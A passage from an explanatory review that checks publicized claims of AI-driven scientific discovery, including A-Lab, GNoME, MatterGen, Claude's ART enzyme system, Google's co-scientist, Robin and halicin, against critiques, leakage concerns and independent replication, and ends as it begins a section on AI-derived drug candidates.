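The original paper's supplementary information lists seven of the 43 as only partial successes because the target made up less than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error among the other 36.

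| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern too poorly to identify the compound | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing showed that the sample was ordered | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because many compounds had several errors. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

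In the eight cases where the structure had changed, the team had replaced the predicted ordered crystal with a disordered one. The original paper disclosed that the team did this when it suspected disorder had caused a poor fit. The change usually improved the fit, but most of the disordered versions were already known.

In another case, A-Lab's scans could not have shown whether the compound was ordered. Ordered MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differs from a known disordered compound mainly by a peak at 9.3°, and the scans started at 10°.

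Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab might have correctly made three of its 58 target compounds (5%). Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

The critics did not have the original measurements in a convenient form, so they reconstructed them from published graphs and warned that their own fits were not definitive. This uncertainty matters most where two models fit about equally well, and less where the published fit misses a large peak that anyone can see in the graph. The critics also suggested that other recipes might produce some of the predicted ordered crystals, and did not claim that these crystals are impossible to make.

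Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave's first comments on LinkedIn in December 2023. Ceder posted more data and argued that it confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner of Florida State University, who was not part of either team, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal, but said a knowledgeable human was still needed to work out what the lab had made.

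Ceder's defense is reasonable for a paper about automation, but the paper also claimed to have discovered new compounds. That claim depends on identifying the compounds correctly, whoever does the analysis.

### The correction and the competing totals

Nature published *Author Correction* in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes. They could not settle the other four with X-rays alone. The team also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which it had mistakenly included in the AI's training data. Reviewers for Nature assessed the new analysis.

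The correction also says that "novel" was open to misinterpretation, and that the team had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original article, which made a claim about the scientific literature. It said the team knew of no previous synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets.

The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title. It acknowledges that researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A one-sentence summary on the PubMed Central archive's copy still refers to 41 novel compounds.

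The various totals differ because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Compounds A-Lab originally reported making by itself | 71% |
| 43 of 58 | Those 41, plus two that people obtained by regrinding and reheating | 74% |
| 43 of 55 | The same 43, leaving out three targets whose stability calculations looked wrong | 78% |
| 40 of 57 | The original 41, minus the compound in the training data | 70% |
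| 36 of 57 | Those 40, minus the four inconclusive ones | 63% |
| 3 of 58 | Compounds that Leeman and colleagues accept | 5% |

The 36 successes in the correction and the 36 compounds in the critics' table of errors are different sets. The critics' set includes the two compounds that needed human help and leaves out the seven partial successes. The correction leaves out those two and includes those seven, because it considers only what the lab made by itself and can count a sample even if it contains a lot of other material. One of the three compounds that the critics accept, Y₃Ga₃In₂O₁₂, also needed regrinding, so they credit A-Lab with making at most two unaided.

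Most of the gap between 63% and 5% comes from disagreement over what the lab was supposed to make. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it produces an ordered or partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues count only the predicted structure, because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. The A-Lab team and the critics can therefore agree that a powder contains a known disordered version of a target but disagree about whether the synthesis succeeded.

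The two groups still disagree about some powders. Szymanski and colleagues say that a model fits each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only if it includes the target, while the critics thought known compounds explained many of the patterns at least as well. Elemental analysis of individual grains or neutron diffraction could resolve some of these cases.

The claim that the A-Lab discovered 41 new materials did not hold up under scrutiny. The lab can, however, plan and carry out syntheses with little human help, and by its makers' revised count it produced some version of 63% of its targets.

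The search for earlier reports failed partly because of how chemists write formulas. The A-Lab team had excluded compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 papers. A disordered compound may appear in the literature under a formula such as Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃. Doubling every number gives MgTi₂NiO₆, the formula of A-Lab's target. To find such matches, researchers have to convert formulas to a common form and then compare the structures.

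### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) generated candidate crystals, partly by substituting elements in known ones, and used neural networks to predict which were stable. It then tested the most promising candidates with DFT calculations and used the results as training data for the next round.

The 2.2 million structures were all more stable, according to these calculations, than any previously known combination of the same atoms. When the team also compared the new structures with each other, only about 381,000 remained on the convex hull. The smaller number is therefore the better measure of how many stable crystals GNoME predicted.

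In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined part of the database and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists usually reserve for compounds that have shown some use.

Some entries looked chemically implausible. One, TbSmF₃₀, has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and its predicted structure contains whole fluorine molecules. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the database, would be impractical because they contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, and actinium's longest-lived isotope has a half-life of about 22 years.

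The most common problem was artificial order. Many entries assign separate positions to rare-earth metals so similar that they would almost certainly mix. Separating them usually lowers the crystal's symmetry, so the problem shows up in statistics for the whole database. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME account for about a third of its structures, and all four lack a center of symmetry, whereas the two most common types in the ICSD both have one.

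Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a structural relative of each in the ICSD. Ten is a small sample, but the share of GNoME's entries with such relatives is probably higher than three-quarters. If it were only three-quarters, all ten entries in a random sample would have relatives about 6% of the time.

A compound can still be new if it has a known relative. Chemists often discover compounds by putting different elements into a familiar structure, and Cheetham and Seshadri count this as discovery. They were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, for a structure common among metal alloys. The objection to many of the other entries is that the predicted ordering of their atoms is probably not real.

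To estimate how widespread this problem is, a group led by Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth trained a neural network on about 71,000 experimentally determined structures (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*). The network predicts from a compound's formula whether different elements would share positions. It was right 90% of the time on structures outside its training data, compared with 65% for always guessing "ordered".

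The network classified 80% to 84% of GNoME's structures as likely to be disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of the Materials Project's purely computational entries. The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter threshold, which wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the test.

The estimate for GNoME is less reliable than the 90% accuracy suggests, because many of its compounds contain four or more elements and they also differ in other ways from those in the training data. The group therefore compared the network's predictions with the earlier critiques. The network flagged nine of the ten entries that Cheetham and Seshadri had picked, and 16 of the 23 A-Lab compounds for which Leeman and colleagues had identified a known disordered version. These tests were small, and the critics had relied on chemical judgment rather than new experiments.

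Even if the estimate is right, the 80% of predictions it covers may still be useful. A disordered compound can be new, and calculations on an ordered version may give a rough idea of its properties. Margraf told the University of Bayreuth that researchers can now detect likely disorder even in very large sets of predictions and apply more suitable calculations to those compounds.

Laboratory work supports some of the predictions. According to the GNoME paper, other researchers had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. GNoME's developers used a 2021 copy of the ICSD, so compounds reported later could serve as a test, and the chemists who made them were not trying to prove GNoME right. Leeman and colleagues, who criticized A-Lab, agreed that such matches count as a success for GNoME.

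The 736 structures are about 0.2% of the 381,000, but this is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The 736 are also unlikely to be typical. Chemists tend to work with affordable ingredients and familiar families of compounds, which probably favors the more realistic predictions.

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it stood by the paper's claims. The claim that GNoME can predict some compounds before chemists make them is confirmed. The popular claim that AI had discovered 2.2 million new materials overstates the result. GNoME produced a large set of predictions, most of which are untested, and many are probably wrong about how the atoms are arranged.

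### MatterGen's test compound

In January 2025, Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, an AI model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. To demonstrate it, the team made a sample of one predicted compound, TaCr₂O₆. They reported that the sample was a disordered version of the predicted structure, with tantalum and chromium sharing the same positions in a ratio of one to two.

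Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this compound was not new. Chemists had described a tantalum chromium oxide with the same structure in the early 1970s. The older compound has equal amounts of the two metals, and each dimension of its repeating unit differs by less than 1% from that of MatterGen's sample. It was also in the reference data that the team used to check whether MatterGen's predictions were new.

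The two published structures look different because one is rotated by 90 degrees. Once they are aligned, their oxygen atoms are in the same positions within measurement error. MatterGen's training data also included three ordered versions of the older compound. A novelty check that treats such versions as different substances can count the same compound several times and still miss it in a new prediction.

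Juelsholt then reanalyzed the X-ray data, which Microsoft had posted online. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the scattered X-rays, especially at large angles. If a model omits vibration, the software may compensate by changing the proportions of the metals, since tantalum has about three times as many electrons as chromium and scatters X-rays much more strongly.

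Including vibration improved the fit. The metal in the compound came out as 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the known compound's equal split than to the one-third tantalum that MatterGen had predicted. The estimated share of leftover chromium oxide in the sample rose from 2% to 10%. Juelsholt cautions that these proportions may also be wrong, because the published data do not fully describe the instrument, and suggests measuring the sample again.

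Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, which is the strongest argument for its novelty. But tantalum and chromium can mix in many proportions, so there is practically no limit to the number of "new" compositions that someone could predict. A new composition might still be valuable if it had much better properties, but this one resists compression less than the known compound does. The Microsoft team measured its resistance at 169 gigapascals, while the known compound reaches 181.

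The claim of a novel material therefore narrows to a new composition within a known series, and Juelsholt's analysis suggests that the sample did not quite have the predicted composition. Apart from some iron-based oxides, which Microsoft's team had already said were probably disordered, Juelsholt could not identify any other publicly available MatterGen prediction as a known compound. He did not contact the team before publishing, but he praised them for acknowledging the problem of disorder and releasing their data.

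### The paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted a paper and claimed in it that a large American company had given an AI tool for materials research to 1,018 scientists, introducing it to different teams at randomly chosen times. With the tool, the scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. The results received wide press coverage, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work.

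Random timing would have made this unusually good evidence, because it would have separated the effect of AI from other differences between the teams. But the paper did not name the company, and outsiders could not inspect its records. They could check the statistics for inconsistencies, but could not confirm that the scientists or materials existed.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts with Acemoglu and Autor, who took them to MIT. After a confidential review, the university announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server and from consideration at an economics journal. MIT also said the author was no longer at the university. It did not publish the review, citing student privacy law.

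Leeman's group could recover A-Lab's measurements from published graphs, and Juelsholt could download MatterGen's data, so both could judge for themselves which compounds the samples contained. Nobody outside MIT's review could similarly check the data behind the 44% figure. MIT's statement removes any reason to rely on that figure, but how much AI tools help materials scientists remains unknown.

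## Checking biological findings made by AI agents

The disputes over A-Lab and MatterGen were mostly about what a powder contained. Biologists often have to establish what something does as well as what it is, which takes experiments on cells or animals. An AI agent can search a DNA database or read thousands of papers in a day, but this produces only a pattern or a hypothesis.

### From a pattern to a finding

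The history of CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing technology, shows that researchers can notice a pattern long before they understand it. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Japan noticed an odd series of repeats in the DNA of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and wrote that they did not know what it was for. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between such repeats often matched viral DNA, which suggested that bacteria use it to recognize past infections.

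Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues tested this idea in 2007 with a bacterium used to make yogurt. Bacteria that survived a virus had added pieces of the virus's DNA between their repeats. Other bacteria became resistant when the team inserted such pieces into their DNA, and lost the resistance when the team removed them. Finding the repeats' function had taken 20 years, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012.

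The first step in checking a pattern or hypothesis from an AI system is to find out whether it is new. In biology this takes more than searching journals, because groups may work on a biological system for years before publishing. A drug may also be new as a treatment for one disease even though researchers have already tried closely related drugs.

The next step is to find out whether the answer was already available to the AI system, a problem researchers call leakage. The answer may have been in its training data, in a document it retrieved, or in the prompt. People with access to the system can check when its training data ends, search the logs for papers it retrieved, and ask the question again without any paper that might reveal the answer.

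Leakage can also be partial. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues announced that AI models trained on DNA had designed working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) compares this to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it that poem's opening line and asking for a long poem about a man who kills an albatross. The result might contain new wording, but it would be poor evidence that the model can write original poetry.

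The next step is a laboratory experiment with controls. Suppose a drug dissolved in alcohol seems to kill cancer cells in a dish. The alcohol might be killing them, so researchers add only alcohol to a second dish of the same cells. They also test the drug on healthy cells, because a drug that kills those too would make a poor medicine. To learn what a gene does, they disable it and look for a change, then restore it and see whether the change goes away.

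Finally, another laboratory should repeat the experiment with its own cells and chemicals, because a team using a contaminated batch of cells can get the same wrong answer every time.

### Anthropic's repeating DNA pattern

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in phage DNA. About 950 agents had found it in 21 hours. It was the first result from a biology laboratory that Anthropic had set up that year.

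The team gave Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) describes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* how one agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. In 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

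One of the reports came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, it then worked out how many copies of the pattern there were and looked for similar systems and earlier papers before reporting the find.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of evenly spaced repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each unit is about 200 letters of DNA long. The arrays hold between 3 and 21 copies, so they run from about 600 to 4,200 letters.

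A repeated DNA sequence is easy to verify once someone points it out. DNA has four letters, so two unrelated stretches of 20 letters would match exactly only about once in a trillion comparisons. But repeats can arise when a cell or virus miscopies its DNA, so finding one does not show that it has a function.

Earlier studies had identified the enzyme in a jumbo phage, a phage with an unusually large genome. Anthropic acknowledged this and claimed only that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene.

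The comparison with CRISPR is based mainly on the layout. CRISPR also has an array of repeats near the genes for its enzymes, and bacteria copy that array into short RNAs that guide the enzymes to their targets. Anthropic's scientists found that the ART array also produces distinct short RNAs. They also looked at data that others had published on an infected *Staphylococcus* bacterium. A quarter of an hour into the infection, up to 8% of all the RNA from the phage consisted of these short RNAs. The phage probably benefits from them, since it makes so much of them.

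Anthropic also noted that only a handful of known systems have the same set of features, and that all of them can be programmed to cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study ART, but ART may do something else. It has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays. Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the short RNAs, and they did not know what the system does for the phage. Researchers could investigate this by disabling the enzyme and comparing how well the altered and normal phages infect bacteria.

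Biologists objected to the word "discovered" for this reason. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

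Feng Zhang of MIT, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the manuscript before the announcement and called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said that the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). These opinions are compatible, since Zhang said only that the system deserved further investigation.

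### Who noticed the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on reporting by the New York Times. He first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published anything about them.

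Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he asked whether Anthropic had used this material to train later models. He told CNN that he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

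Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. The claim about training goes further than the company's general policy for consumer accounts. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may train on chats if the user allows it, and may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy whether Mestre's chats were in the training data, and have only Anthropic's statement about the model it used.

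The agents' logs are some evidence against leakage. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude recognized the repeats while reading the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings make it plausible that the agent noticed the pattern without help, but they do not rule out that something in its training made it more likely to look there. An outside auditor with access to the training data could search it for Mestre's drafts or the nickname "jumbotron". Only the company can inspect that data now, as was also the case in the Navier–Stokes credit dispute.

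Neither question has a public answer yet. Anthropic's scientists posted their manuscript on a preprint server on October 11, and five days later Recul described the dispute as still open. Anthropic updated its announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), on October 28, and it still lists the system's function as unknown.

Of the four claims in the announcement, the one that the pattern is real has the most support. Mestre's objection strengthens it, because he says his team found the same thing. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes likewise told the New York Times that many researchers knew about these systems. The pattern's novelty remains undecided. Anthropic may have been first to publish, but Mestre could release dated files to show that he noticed the repeats earlier.

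Claude had more human direction in making the discovery than Anthropic's announcement described. The announcement limited the role of the company's scientists to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but in the technical report Yoon and colleagues describe a later phase in which they directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

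Nobody can judge how important ART is until someone learns what it does. The discovery claim as a whole is therefore undecided.

### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, produces hypotheses for people to test. It is a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. Some agents propose ideas, others criticize them, and a tournament ranks the ideas by comparing them in pairs. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on three biological problems.

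José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, provided the best-known test. His group had found identical stretches of DNA, called cf-PICIs, in several species of bacteria and wanted to know how they had spread between species. cf-PICIs travel with the help of phages. A typical phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only certain species.

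A cf-PICI makes its own shell but has no tail. Penadés's group had discovered that the tailless shells leave the cell and join tails from phages that infect other species, which lets them inject their DNA into a new species. The group had not published this when it gave the co-scientist the question. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs spread between species by using tails from different phages.

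Penadés told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not. But his group had already published part of the answer in a 2023 paper called *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the co-scientist had received this paper along with the question.

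The 2023 paper gave only part of the answer. The researchers then thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, so the co-scientist still had to suggest that it could use tails from phages of other species. That was a smaller step than proposing that cf-PICIs take phage tails at all, and the question it was given, how the DNA moved between species, pointed toward it. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist.

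The people who wrote the prompt also knew the answer. Even if they tried not to reveal it, they knew which facts mattered and could leave out the many irrelevant ones they had considered earlier. A fairer test would be to have someone who does not know the answer write the prompt, and to ask the question both with and without the 2023 paper.

The hypothesis is correct. Penadés's group did its experiments before seeing the system's answer, so the AI could not have influenced them. The hypothesis was not new to the group, and Google made this clear by presenting the case as a match with unpublished results. The claim that the system reached the idea independently holds only for the last step, which it took from information that people had selected.

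The BBC reported in its headline that AI had cracked in two days a "superbug problem" that took scientists years. The scientists spent part of those years on the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, which the co-scientist did not do. The result helps microbiologists explain how bacteria exchange genes, but it is not a treatment for resistant infections.

### Liver fibrosis and leukemia

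For the other two problems, scientists ran new experiments after the co-scientist made its suggestions. The prompt therefore could not have revealed the results, although earlier papers could still have hinted at them.

Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, asked the co-scientist for drug targets for liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue. He wanted targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and it suggested three. His team used a signaling protein to trigger scarring in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory, and tested drugs against the three targets. Guan, Peltz and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that drugs for two of the targets reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

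Peltz had also chosen two targets himself, and drugs for those did not work. The comparison is too small to show that the AI was better at choosing. If two of the five targets work, someone picking three at random has a 3 in 10 chance of including both.

Both of the successful targets already had links to liver fibrosis. One was a group of enzymes called histone deacetylases, which vorinostat blocks. In 1999 Niki and colleagues showed that another drug that blocks these enzymes stopped rat liver cells from turning into the cells that produce scar tissue. In 2015 Ding and colleagues published a paper on the other target, titled *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis*. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were well established as treatments against scarring and that there was "nothing new here".

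The organoid experiments therefore support the claim that the drugs reduce scarring in human cells, but the finding is considerably less novel than claimed. Earlier work used mainly animals and their cells, so the tests in human organoids did add evidence. The AI picked promising options from a literature that already contained strong hints, which can save a researcher time. Peltz's result doesn't establish that vorinostat would help a patient.

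The co-scientist suggested existing drugs as possible new treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues report that one of them, binimetinib, inhibited a line of leukemia cells at a very low concentration, 7 nanomolar. But binimetinib was already a known candidate. It blocks a growth signal that is overactive in many cancers, and Maiti and colleagues had published a trial of it in leukemia patients in 2019.

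The team therefore also asked for candidates with no earlier evidence in this disease. Of three such suggestions, the compound KIRA6 gave the clearest result, inhibiting one leukemia cell line at 13 nanomolar. Inhibiting other leukemia cell lines took much higher concentrations, so the 13 nanomolar figure alone overstates the drug's potency.

KIRA6 is supposed to block IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. In 2019, Mahameed and colleagues found that it also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that drives the growth of some leukemias. The fact that KIRA6 kills leukemia cells therefore does not show that the reasoning about IRE1α was right. Researchers could test that reasoning by removing IRE1α from the cells and then adding KIRA6. If the drug killed them just as easily, it would be working in some other way.

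Some laboratory tests support the claim that KIRA6 can inhibit leukemia cells, and its use against this cancer may be new. The team that made the claim and its collaborators ran the tests, so the claim remains unsettled until another laboratory repeats them. It will take longer to learn whether the finding is important, because many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish but few become medicines.

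### Robin and ripasudil

The co-scientist leaves the analysis of experiments to people. Robin, which the nonprofit FutureHouse announced in May 2025, also interprets the results and uses them to choose the next experiment. In *Robin: A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) say that Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and main figures in the paper, while people did the laboratory work and wrote the text.

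FutureHouse's scientists asked Robin to find treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. A layer of cells behind the retina, called the retinal pigment epithelium, swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for a drug that would make this layer swallow more of these pieces.

The scientists tested the suggested drugs on ARPE-19, a widely used line of human cells from this layer. They measured how much fluorescent material the cells took in and compared the results with untreated cells. In the first round, uptake increased with Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's shape and movement. Robin analyzed the data and proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and increased uptake more than Y-27632 did.

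Robin also suggested measuring which genes became more active after treatment. One of them was ABCA1, which makes a pump that removes fats from cells. This could be relevant because fatty deposits build up behind the retina in macular degeneration. But ABCA1 could have become more active as a side effect, so the team would need to block it and see whether the drug still increased uptake.

Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that ripasudil had "never previously been proposed" for dry macular degeneration. That may be true of the exact drug and disease, but eye researchers already knew the drug class well. Doctors in Japan have used ripasudil eye drops to treat glaucoma since 2014. In 2015 Zandi and colleagues linked ROCK, the enzyme that ripasudil blocks, to macular degeneration. They found that blocking one form of the enzyme in mice reduced the abnormal blood vessel growth seen in the wet form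 of the disease.

The experiment also falls far short of showing that the drug would treat the disease. ARPE-19 cells grow easily, but they often lack features of mature cells in the eye, including their dark pigment. A drug that changes a cell's shape might make it take in more test particles without helping it digest real debris. Even if the drug did both, faster removal of debris might not slow the loss of vision.

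FutureHouse's result supports the narrow claim that ripasudil increases uptake in one kind of cell. This claim remains undecided because FutureHouse's own scientists ran the experiment, so it was not an independent check. Only the use of ripasudil for this disease is new, since it is a known eye drug and others had already connected its class of drugs with the disease. The claim about Robin's part is unusually specific, and readers can compare it with the published methods, but people still chose the disease and carried out the experiments. The abstract calls ripasudil "a novel treatment", which goes beyond the evidence because the team had not treated an animal or a patient.

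### Halicin in other laboratories

Antibiotics are easier for outsiders to test. A laboratory can buy a compound, add different amounts to dishes of bacteria and see by the next day how much it takes to stop them from growing. Researchers call that amount the minimum inhibitory concentration.

In February 2020 a team at MIT published *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues). The team tested 2,335 compounds on *E. coli* and used the results to train a neural network to predict from a compound's structure whether it would stop the bacteria from growing. The team then applied the network to about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had developed or studied as drugs.

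The team tested 99 of the compounds that the network rated highly, and 51 worked. As a control, it also tested 63 compounds from the bottom of the ranking, and only two worked. Without that control, readers could not have known whether the network's ranking was useful or the collection simply contained many antibacterial compounds.

One of the 51 was a compound that researchers had earlier investigated for diabetes, which the team named halicin. It stopped the growth of *E. coli* at 2 micrograms per milliliter and also worked against several drug-resistant bacteria. In mice, it cleared infections with *Acinetobacter baumannii* and *Clostridioides difficile*, two common causes of hospital infections.

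Other laboratories then tested halicin. In Saudi Arabia, Booq and colleagues confirmed in *Assessment of the Antibacterial Efficacy of Halicin against Pathogenic Bacteria* (2021) that it stops a range of bacteria, including drug-resistant strains. They generally needed higher concentrations than the MIT team had reported for *E. coli*, but the two groups used different strains, which can explain such a gap. At Indiana University, Higashihira and colleagues reported in *Halicin Is Effective Against Staphylococcus aureus Biofilms In Vitro* (2022) that the drug also worked against that species' biofilms, the slimy layers in which bacteria are especially hard to kill.

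The claim that halicin kills bacteria is confirmed. The novelty claim holds for its use as a broad antibiotic. The molecule itself was already known, and the MIT team did not say it was new. Its structure differs from those of most antibiotics, but like the older antibiotic metronidazole, it has a nitro group attached to a ring.

The network ranked the compounds, while people made the training data, chose which collection to search and ran every experiment. Leakage is a smaller concern here than with a language model, because the network was trained on a defined list of test results, not on the scientific literature.

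Halicin's medical importance is still unknown. It stopped bacteria in a dish and cured mice, which are good reasons to keep studying it, but trials in patients would have to show that a safe dose reaches the infection and works.

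## Checking drug candidates in clinical trials

Many compounds that cure mice don't help people, so a claim that AI has discovered a medicine needs to be tested in clinical trials. These trials take years, and the first AI-derived candidates have only recently reached the later stages.

### What each phase tests

In Phase 1, researchers usually give a drug to between 20 and 100 healthy volunteers, starting with low doses, to see what side effects it causes and how long it stays in the blood. Phase 2 trials enroll patients, often a few dozen to a few hundred, to choose a dose and look for early signs that the drug works. Companies sometimes split this phase into a small 2a trial and a larger 2b trial. Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit is real and large enough to justify the risks, typically in hundreds or thousands of patients.

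Passing Phase 1 is little evidence that a drug works, because healthy volunteers have no disease for it to treat and an inactive pill would also pass.

Patients often get better or worse for reasons unrelated to a drug. Researchers therefore compare patients who get the drug with a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment. They assign patients to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug.

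The primary endpoint is the main outcome researchers choose before the trial starts. Without one, they could measure 20 things and announce whichever looked best. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, at least one of the 20 would still have a 64% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. The primary endpoint of an early trial is often safety, so a company can truthfully announce that a trial "met its primary endpoint" even if the drug did not help anyone.

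Companies usually run the trials of their own drugs, so even a rigorous trial may not be an independent check. Blinding and a public record of the planned endpoints limit how much a company can influence the result. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the data themselves before approving a drug.

### What "AI-discovered" means for a drug

AI may contribute to a drug candidate in three ways. It may choose the target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. It may design the drug. Or it may match an existing drug to a new disease, as Robin did when it proposed ripasudil for macular degeneration.

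What a trial tests depends on what AI contributed. If AI picked a new target, a successful trial supports the idea that the target matters in the disease. If AI designed a molecule for a target that existing drugs already act on successfully, most of the doubt about the target has been resolved, and the trial mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and better than its rivals. If AI proposed a new use for an existing drug, the drug has already passed safety tests and can move quickly into large trials.

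### The inhibitor designed in weeks

In September 2019, Alex Zhavoronkov and colleagues at the company Insilico Medicine and several other institutions announced that a generative model had designed new inhibitors of DDR1, an enzyme involved in fibrosis, or scarring. The design work took 21 days, and by day 46 the team had made and tested six compounds. Four blocked the enzyme in a test tube, and two of these also worked in cells, as the review *Decoding organ fibrosis* notes. The team gave one to mice to see how long it stayed in the blood.

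The chemists Patrick Walters and Mark Murcko objected in 2020 that the best compound closely resembled ponatinib, a leukemia drug already on the market that also blocks DDR1. The main difference was that a ring of atoms replaced one chemical group, a substitution chemists often make. The model's training data had included known DDR1 inhibitors.

The compound did block the enzyme, and nobody had described that exact molecule before. The objection that it was a variant of a known drug narrows the claim, because medicinal chemists routinely make such variants. The time saved was also a small part of the total time needed to develop a drug. Insilico's most advanced drug, a different compound for a different target, entered Phase 3 seven years after the DDR1 paper.

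### Rentosertib

That drug is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it.

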